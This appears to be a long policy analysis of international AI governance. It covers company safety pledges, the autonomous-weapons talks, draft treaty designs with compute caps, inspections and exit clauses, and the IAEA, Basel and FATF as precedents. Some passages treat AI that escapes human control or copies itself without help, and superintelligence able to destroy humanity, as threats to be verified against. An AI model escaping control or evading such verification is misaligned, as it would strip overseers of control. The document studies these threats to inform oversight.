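By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish changed little for them. The other nine, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published after the summit, and the public deadline probably prompted at least some of them to do so. Several companies missed the deadline, and nobody penalised them.

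Companies' promises to stop have proved less reliable than their promises to publish. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a commitment to halt training whenever it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping would do little good if others carried on. Both companies had made their promises without any assurance about what their competitors would do.

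The credibility argument for treaties describes this problem. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and influence over the technology, so it has reason to promise more if a rule binds everyone. Legislators have since made some promises binding. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act regulates the models with the greatest risks. The sulphur pledge became law in a similar way, but these AI laws are domestic.

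### How well the theory fits

| | Legal force | Depth | Precision | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force | Low, and about zero for the EU on companies | Low, except on procedure | Reports to the other parties once in force |
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Pledge | Low | Low | Policy database |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Pledge | High on surveillance, mostly low elsewhere | Moderate | Governments' own reports |
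| G7 code (2023) | Pledge addressed to companies | Close to zero for states, moderate for some companies | Moderate | Voluntary answers that nobody verifies |
| Summit declarations (2023–2026) | Pledges | Low, apart from the Seoul thresholds | Low | None |
| Seoul company promises (2024) | Company promises | High for companies without a framework | Moderate, since companies set their own thresholds | Publication |

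The treaty is much as Raustiala would expect. Its benefits are spread across the public, few organised groups stood to lose money from a breach, and governments could advertise the first binding agreement on AI without having to explain how much it required. Its two largest concessions, on companies and national security, limit what a government could be found to have breached.

The other half of the theory, that states will promise more when an agreement is not legally binding, fits these agreements poorly. States promised more only in UNESCO's clause on surveillance and the missed Seoul thresholds. A non-binding pledge helps a government that wants to be ambitious but worries about falling short. Most governments had not decided what they wanted from frontier developers, or did not want to slow down their own, so the choice of form made little difference to them.

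The idea that non-binding texts are more precise has better support. Schwab and colleagues found 101 domestic instruments relevant to general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only five of the twenty binding instruments defined general-purpose AI or a similar term, compared with nearly half of the others. But definitions are only one part of precision, and a strategy document may define a term just to explain it to readers.

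The same study found that none of these jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The EU can require this because it has courts, regulators and a large market from which it can exclude companies. Roughly the same conditions made deep and binding rules possible in trade, and the Council of Europe convention has none of them.

### Autonomous weapons: a dispute over form

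Governments have argued for thirteen years about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and much of the argument has been about whether to negotiate a treaty. The discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, even though a protocol binds only the states that accept it.

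The method worked in 1995, when the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But no major power depended on those lasers, whereas several are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and armies already use AI to help find targets.

Countries have made several non-binding agreements on military AI. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty countries have endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The Pentagon's own rules already required most of this, so the United States had to change little. Even non-binding agreements have become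 harder to reach. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on military AI, and neither the United States nor China signed.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". This let the experts continue their work while the parties put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding until the review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

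Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Mills's *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the conference's failure to American and Russian opposition.

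The talks ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have until 2028 to do it. The instrument could become a binding protocol only if a later meeting agrees by consensus. The 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument, so the new one goes further, but the instrument's legal status remains open.

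The compliance cushion explains little of this. A government controls its own weapons and can be fairly sure whether it will comply, and Russia could have let others write a protocol and then declined to join. The dispute looks more like the one over forests in 1992, when opponents blocked a convention that might have required nothing at first. Even a treaty that Russia never joined could make its weapons look illegitimate and discourage other countries from supplying parts for them. The United States has also long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, which is a reason to oppose starting negotiations as well as any treaty they produce.

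Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention. Governments frustrated by the same consensus rule did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines completely, and more than 160 states eventually joined. Supporters could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can start treaty talks by majority vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3.

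A treaty made this way could be much deeper, because its opponents would not take part in the negotiations. It would also leave out the states with the most advanced weapons, as the landmine ban did. That ban still reduced the use and trade of landmines, including to some extent by countries outside it. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew in late 2025 and early 2026 because they wanted landmines for their defence. Parties to a ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure if a neighbour that refused to join built up a large stock of them.

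### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have both signed several broad texts, including the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. In 2024 the UN General Assembly also adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop it. Bilateral agreements have been rarer. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. US officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about restrictions on the sale of advanced chips.

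Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a more specific commitment in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments announced this in separate accounts of the meeting. They signed no treaty, agreed on no common definition of human control and set up no way to verify compliance.

The commitment probably required nothing of either side at the time. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and there is no evidence that China planned to let a machine decide. Its value is that it may restrain a later government. If early-warning systems become faster and leaders have only minutes to respond, they will be more tempted to automate part of the decision, and a president who did so would have to break a public promise.

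A treaty with the same words would make that promise harder to abandon, but it would not solve the main problem, which is that neither government could be confident the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but the software that launches them could look the same from outside whether or not a human has the final say. Legal force would therefore add less credibility here than it did to the treaties on nuclear missiles. The informal promise needed no ratification, and the two presidents could agree on it while their governments were in dispute over chips, trade and Taiwan.

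## Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI

A treaty that stopped companies from training their next models would require far more of the United States and China than the promise about nuclear weapons that their presidents made in Lima. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early December 2026 governments had not done so. Researchers have meanwhile worked out in some detail what a treaty could include.

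### Whether frontier AI suits a treaty or a pledge

The compliance cushion should matter most where a government can't be sure of keeping its promise. With frontier AI, how sure it can be depends on what it promises. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can do it, so the American or Chinese government could stop large training runs about as reliably as it can take warheads off its missiles. It would be much less sure of stopping research into better training methods, because more people can do that research and they need less equipment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A government that promised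 to stop such research would have reason to fear that a few of these people would put it in breach.

Governments are also unsure what a limit would cost them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that unrestricted AI would raise economic growth substantially and for a long time, which would make a cap extremely expensive. If the technology disappoints, the same cap would cost little. For a government with this worry, a way to leave the treaty if the cost proves too high matters more than an easier target.

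The case for legal force is stronger because a country could gain a lot by cheating. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, and Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A country that secretly kept training during a joint pause could therefore take or extend the lead within a year.

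Whether leaders would want that lead depends on how dangerous they think it would be. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, so they think cheating only appears to benefit the cheater. Many experts are less certain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. If both governments shared the institute's view, and each knew that the other did, a pledge might be enough, as it largely was for short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. A treaty with inspections would help most if each government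 took the danger seriously but doubted that the other did.

Inspectors would find some violations much more easily than others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Governments can track chips through a short supply chain and notice the electricity a large data centre uses. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to discover a big secret project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. A rule against large training runs could therefore be stringent and credible, but a rule against research would be much harder to trust, even if it were legally binding.

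Only two states, the United States and China, are essential for now, which should make negotiations simpler than they were on forests. But either can veto an agreement, and their rivalry makes them want firm guarantees while also making them reluctant to accept limits. They also could not leave other countries out for long. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two without global enforcement would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

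Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material, under which it accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

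Treaty members could also withhold chips from non-members. Safety from a dangerous model is a public good, but access to chips is a club good, as trade in CFCs was under the Montreal Protocol. Regjeringen.no's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* describes a group, already led by the United States, that was launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and raw materials. Its stated aims are secure supply and innovation, not limits on AI. American export controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips, and the more it succeeds, the less a treaty could offer or deny it. Finished models are even harder to withhold, because anyone can copy one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

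At first glance, the politics seem to fit the conditions under which Raustiala expects a binding but shallow agreement. Everyone would benefit a little from a lower risk of catastrophe, while the costs would fall on a few rich companies and their investors. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules.

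Some companies want rules that would also bind their competitors. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. DuPont was in a similar position in the ozone negotiations, but it had other chemicals to sell once governments banned CFCs. An AI company barred from training its next model has no obvious replacement for it, so companies are more likely to support compulsory testing than a cap on training.

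### Four designs

Scher and colleagues published the most demanding proposal, a full draft with fifteen articles, in November 2025. It would be a treaty, although they call it an "agreement", because it has parties, a date of entry into force and a withdrawal clause. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which developers measure training. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to stop research that brings superintelligence closer.

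The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. It avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Whether someone has violated the treaty would therefore depend mostly on those limits rather than on the definition.

Within 120 days, each member would have to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a monitored site. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would control the treaty. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site with 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, a weakness GATT's dispute system shared. The draft partly makes up for this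 by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting each run its own intelligence effort.

The council could also amend the treaty by consensus, and the amendment would bind every other member without a vote. A country such as India or Brazil would therefore be promising to follow whatever the United States and China later agreed on. This would make the treaty easy to update but much riskier for such countries to join.

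A member could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then pursued superintelligence, other members could still take "protective actions" against it, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers would dispute that this right covers an attack on a data centre whose owners have not attacked anyone. This exit clause would therefore reassure a cautious government much less than an ordinary exit clause would.

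Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of developers' models, security and management above a threshold of computing power. The treaty would set no fixed limit on training, but an international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies like the British one, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

How deep this treaty would be depends largely on whether the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty could therefore be fairly shallow if the institutes had to show danger before pausing a model, because they might seldom succeed. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues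 review would instead require developers to show safety. Developers might then never be able to continue, and the same audits could produce something close to a ban.

Finke focuses on how an agreement should end. He assumes that China and NATO members accept a cap on computing power but cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He examined the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set a goal that would end the treaty once states reached it. Most only specify when a dissatisfied member may leave.

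Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. A member that gave notice when an outsider started building one would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could use it. The short notice protects members against outsiders, but it would give them little time to respond if another member left.

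Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested the least demanding treaty in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. He asked governments to explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps an institution with some of the IAEA's functions (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He wanted rigorous testing before companies release models and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, but he said it was too late to call for a halt. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework. Neither leader presented a draft treaty, and any hard obligations would probably come later, in protocols.

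| | Legal force | Depth | Review | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Treaty | Very high: a ban on large training runs and some research | Inspectors on site, but the US and China can each block a challenge inspection | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Treaty | Moderate to very high, depending on who must prove safety or danger | Audits, with institutes able to pause development | No fixed ban to lift; work continues unless the institutes find the risk unacceptable |
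| Finke | Treaty, with reputation as the main sanction | High at first if the cap is below current practice | New organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap | Ends after 5 years unless extended; 4 months' notice |
| Singapore's idea | Framework convention | Low until protocols follow | Possible new institution | Nothing drafted |

### Two declarations without Washington or Beijing

Five days before Balakrishnan's speech, Finland and Norway launched a declaration that Singapore also signed. The declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international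 institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

At its launch, the declaration had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Kenya. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France and Japan had not signed at that point.

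Garekar describes the declaration as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the text. The signatories address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot impose legal requirements on one another. They ask governments only to explore the idea of an international institution. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that Norwegian experts called the declaration toothless and that one of them, Professor Morten Goodwin, said it had no real power.

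The declaration fits poorly with the theory that dropping legal force frees governments to ask for more. The leaders ran no risk of breaching it, the two states with a veto were absent, and hardly any of the leading developers were based in the signatories' countries, so most of the burden would have fallen on others. The leaders still chose cautious wording, perhaps because they hoped the United States and China would join later. The declaration remains open to other leaders.

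A second declaration seven weeks later was signed by fewer governments but included companies. The leaders of nine countries, among them Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed it in Paris on 9 November, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States and China again did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

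The pledge's promise about training goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, which largely leaves that stage out. Other promises are heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing practices. A company that already works with outside testers can keep that promise without changing anything. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. How much this requires depends on each country's standards, because the declaration sets no level of risk at which a company must stop.

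### How a computing cap loses its depth

Three of the four treaty designs depend on a threshold of computing power. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals for international agreements set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Such thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists.

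But developers keep getting the same abilities from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a factor of about six. If a treaty sets a cap of *C* operations and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the cap permits a model that would have needed *C* × *g*ᵗ operations when the cap was set.

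| Years after the cap takes effect | Permitted training in starting-year terms, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × the cap | 6 × the cap |
| 2 | 9 × | 36 × |
| 3 | 27 × | 216 × |
| 5 | 243 × | 7,776 × |

Suppose the parties set the cap at 10²⁴ operations because they fear the abilities of models that need 10²⁶. At the faster rate, developers could reach those abilities without exceeding the cap in a little over two and a half years. The treaty would then no longer stop developers from building the models it was meant to prevent, even if its text stayed the same and everyone complied.

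To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the parties would have to halve the cap about every four and a half months. After two and a half years, the cap would be close to 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, and their draft lets people own 16 such chips without declaring them. Inspectors would then have to look for violations in small offices as well as in huge data centres.

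Evidence from Anthropic suggests that high compute thresholds have already lost much of their effect. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A treaty that banned training above that threshold would have had a depth of zero for most of those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so other governments could not safely rely on outside estimates to verify compliance.

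The sixfold rate might not continue under a treaty, because companies achieved it while free to run as many experiments as they could afford. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so governments would probably slow the search for better methods if they limited the chips available for experiments as well as for final training runs. Scher and colleagues want to ban much of that research outright for the same reason. But a single discovery can also bring sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven. A similar discovery made in secret could make a carefully chosen cap ineffective.

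### Keeping the limit up to date

Negotiators can put numerical limits in an annex that is easier to change than the treaty itself, much like the Montreal Protocol's adjustable schedules. Scher and colleagues expect a real AI treaty would leave many details to annexes. However, domestic courts can refuse to enforce later changes. In 2006 an American appeals court held that it could not enforce later decisions by the Montreal parties as law without action by Congress. An American AI company might make the same argument against a cap lowered through an annex.

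Annual meetings to revise the threshold would be too slow, because the cap could loosen sixfold between them. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year. Other researchers they cite recommend revisions as often as every couple of months, which only a standing technical body could make.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of such a body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and the United States or China could veto it. If the two disagreed, the old cap would return. This favors whichever country wants weaker limits, because it can block reductions and wait for better algorithms without having to persuade anyone to raise the cap.

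The parties could reverse that advantage by making the cap fall automatically, for example by half every six months, unless they agreed to stop. A country that wanted looser rules would then have to persuade the others. But the parties might choose the wrong rate. If efficiency improved threefold a year while the cap fell sixfold, the treaty would become twice as strict each year without the parties having decided to tighten it.

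A sunset clause, which ends an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it, can help when governments do not know how burdensome a cap will be. A government may accept a strict cap for five years that it would refuse to accept permanently. But Finke warns that companies that expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. Rivals may also fail to agree on a successor, as happened with New START. Members could reduce this risk by letting the caps expire but keeping the duties to register chips and admit inspectors, so that they would not have to rebuild the verification system.

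Governments could also define the limit by what a model can do. Finke's examples are copying itself without help and carrying out serious cyberattacks. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, but the parties would need tests that a developer could not manipulate, and they might discover a violation only after the dangerous model existed. Agreeing on such limits is hard, as the missed Seoul thresholds showed. A sensible treaty might use computing power to decide which models to examine and test results to decide which ones to stop, as the conditional treaty roughly does.

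### What governments should negotiate first

Timing is a good argument for seeking a binding treaty as soon as possible. Each year, inspectors have more chips to find and a violator needs fewer of them. Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training because competitors had made no such commitment, and a law that covered all of them would remove that reason. The main difficulty is that the United States and China, the two essential governments, don't want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and neither signed even the mild declarations of 2026. If campaigners insist on a binding agreement anyway, they may get one like the Moscow Treaty, with a cap above anything that developers plan to train.

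Others would begin with pledges, which governments can make quickly. The Paris Declaration followed the Finnish and Norwegian one by seven weeks. Governments would also learn from shared tests and incident reports which rules they could keep, and they might later make those rules binding, as they did with sulphur emissions and dolphin protection. Scher and colleagues also propose to build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. But the sulphur pledges came from the governments that had to cut emissions, while the states that would have to change most on AI have not joined the latest pledges. Those that signed have learned little about whether the United States or China could accept real limits.

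A framework convention on Singapore's model would give every country a seat, including those that have no advanced models but would suffer if one caused a disaster. Balakrishnan argued that no international approach will last unless all states have a meaningful stake in it. A permanent forum could also react faster than a new conference when opinion changed, as it did after scientists confirmed that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. The ozone negotiators still took two years to get from a convention to their first binding cuts, and the climate negotiators took five. If the computation needed to build a given model fell sixfold each year, an AI convention that took five years to produce a protocol would begin to limit models after that computation had fallen by a factor of almost 8,000. Opponents could also block the convention from the start, as they did with forests and, so far, with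 autonomous weapons.

Finke proposes that members accept a strict cap immediately and spend the next five years working out when to relax it, rather than starting with principles, as is usual. This order suits a fast-moving technology better, but governments would have to accept the most expensive obligation when they know least about what it will cost.

A small, deep agreement between the United States and China suits frontier AI better than the other options. The two countries have the most to fear from each other's cheating, and they would need to verify fairly few sites. They could later use their influence over chip supplies to bring in other countries. But they distrust each other more than almost any other pair of governments, and their officials have found it hard to agree on much less ambitious measures. Other countries might also resent rules that two powers wrote for everyone,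 particularly if those rules kept them from building their own AI industries. A narrower agreement might be more realistic, such as one requiring the two governments to notify each other of very large training runs. This would reveal something about their plans without requiring either to stop.

Some people would prefer no international agreement. A cap could delay medical and scientific advances, and a mistaken rule would be hard to correct if changing it required the consent of rivals. Scher and colleagues admit that their own plan, which centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, could help an authoritarian government. Opponents of an agreement would instead have countries regulate companies at home and invest in defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Those measures would also be useful under any of the other approaches. But Scher and colleagues point out that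 attackers may get a new capability before defenders are prepared, and no country's domestic law can stop a developer abroad from creating it. Strict domestic rules could also put a country's companies behind foreign competitors, which would give its legislators a reason to weaken the rules.

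## International AI agencies: founding treaties and actual powers

People who doubt that domestic rules are enough often call for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, and António Guterres said the next month that he favoured the idea. Singapore's 2026 proposal also used the agency as a partial model.

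An international AI agency raises three separate questions: whether a treaty establishes it, whether its decisions legally bind states, and what states must let it do, such as enter buildings or examine records. An agency can have a founding treaty and still have no right to inspect most of its members, which is roughly how the IAEA began.

### Where the IAEA's inspection powers come from

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect in July 1957. It lets inspectors check projects that the agency supplies or supports, and anything else a state asks them to check. A member state that requests neither support nor inspections must pay its share of the budget but need not admit inspectors. Israel has been a member since 1957, and the IAEA has never inspected its reactor at Dimona, which most experts believe produced the plutonium for Israeli nuclear weapons.

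The duty to accept inspections comes mostly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that it is not diverting nuclear material to bombs. A separate agreement between each state and the IAEA sets out the details. Under the standard agreement, the state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

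This system worked badly against a government that left things out of its declaration. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s while the government ran a secret weapons programme in other buildings there and elsewhere. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved as a model in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and some research. Inspectors can ask to enter other places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours at a site they are already visiting, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

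| | Date | What it lets the IAEA do | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | In force 1957 | Inspect its own projects and whatever a state submits | About 180 members |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force 1970 | Nothing directly; obliges states without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements | About 190 parties |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Standard text from 1972 | Check all declared nuclear material, and ask for special inspections elsewhere | More than 180 states |
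| Additional Protocol | Model text from 1997 | Get wider declarations and short-notice access | More than 140 states |

States have accepted less than the numbers in the last column suggest. About half the states with comprehensive agreements have so little nuclear material that a short protocol suspends most of the inspection provisions for them. The Additional Protocol is optional, and Argentina and Brazil, which can both enrich uranium, have long declined to sign it.

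The IAEA also has few ways to force a state to comply. Its 35-member board can demand urgent action under a safeguards agreement, cut off the agency's help and report a violation to the UN Security Council. In 1993 the board demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal that year, but withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed binding sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have even less power over the United States and China, since each could veto any penalty against itself.

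The IAEA's safety standards for reactors are only advice, except where they concern the agency's own operations or projects it assists. So even for the IAEA, whether a decision is binding depends on the kind of decision.

### Shallow for some parties, deep for others

The NPT lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons but forbids them to help other countries get any. Article VI requires the five to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but not to disarm by any date. In these countries, the IAEA inspects only some of the civilian sites that their governments have offered for inspection. The treaty is shallow for them, meaning that it changes little of what they would have done anyway, except where they would have helped allies get a bomb.

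The treaty was also shallow for a country like Samoa, which had no reactors and no prospect of a weapons programme. It was deeper for South Korea, which had begun secret work towards a bomb in the early 1970s and ratified in 1975 under heavy American pressure. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined in 1991. Its commitment was shallower than it appears, because the government had already decided for its own reasons to give the bombs up, so the treaty mainly let inspectors confirm that they were gone.

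Many parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never wanted nuclear weapons, which makes the treaty's overall effect hard to estimate. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in 2016 by estimating each country's general willingness to join arms control treaties. They still found that countries that ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Advocates of an IAEA for AI seldom mention this division. An AI agency with the same division would inspect countries with no frontier developers and leave the two leading AI powers mostly free to continue. That might suit Washington and Beijing, and it would slow the spread of dangerous models. It would do little about the danger from the most advanced models, because companies build them in those two countries.

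### Precise standards with no treaty behind them

Central bank governors from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in late 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. It has no founding treaty, and under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. Its standards have become even more exact since the 8 percent capital rule of 1988. They now require a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, to equal at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent.

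More than a hundred countries eventually adopted rules based on the 1988 accord. A working group of the committee reported in 1999 that the average capital ratio of large banks in the founding countries had risen from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. Investors also wanted safer banks in those years, so the rise cannot be attributed entirely to the accord.

The committee now reviews whether members have put its standards into domestic law. In 2014 it judged the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. The EU kept most of the rules it had been faulted for and faced no penalty. The last major package, agreed in 2017, was due to apply from January 2023, but the United States had not adopted it by the end of 2025. Because the standards are not binding, both could easily depart from the parts they disliked.

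The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, also has no treaty, but its reviews are harsher. Its assessors read a country's laws, spend about two weeks interviewing officials and banks, and grade the country on 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of whether its system works. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan. The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

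Listing seems to lead countries to change their laws. Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF requires, and she attributed much of this to pressure from banks and investors. In a 2021 paper for the IMF, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Part of this large effect may reflect other troubles in the listed countries, but even a smaller one would give governments reason to take the list seriously.

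It is less clear that the laws achieve much. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent ten years earlier. But only 9 percent effectively ensured that authorities could find out who really owned a company. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues that many poor countries adopted expensive rules mainly because they feared blacklisting or were copying respectable countries, and that the rules caught few criminals.

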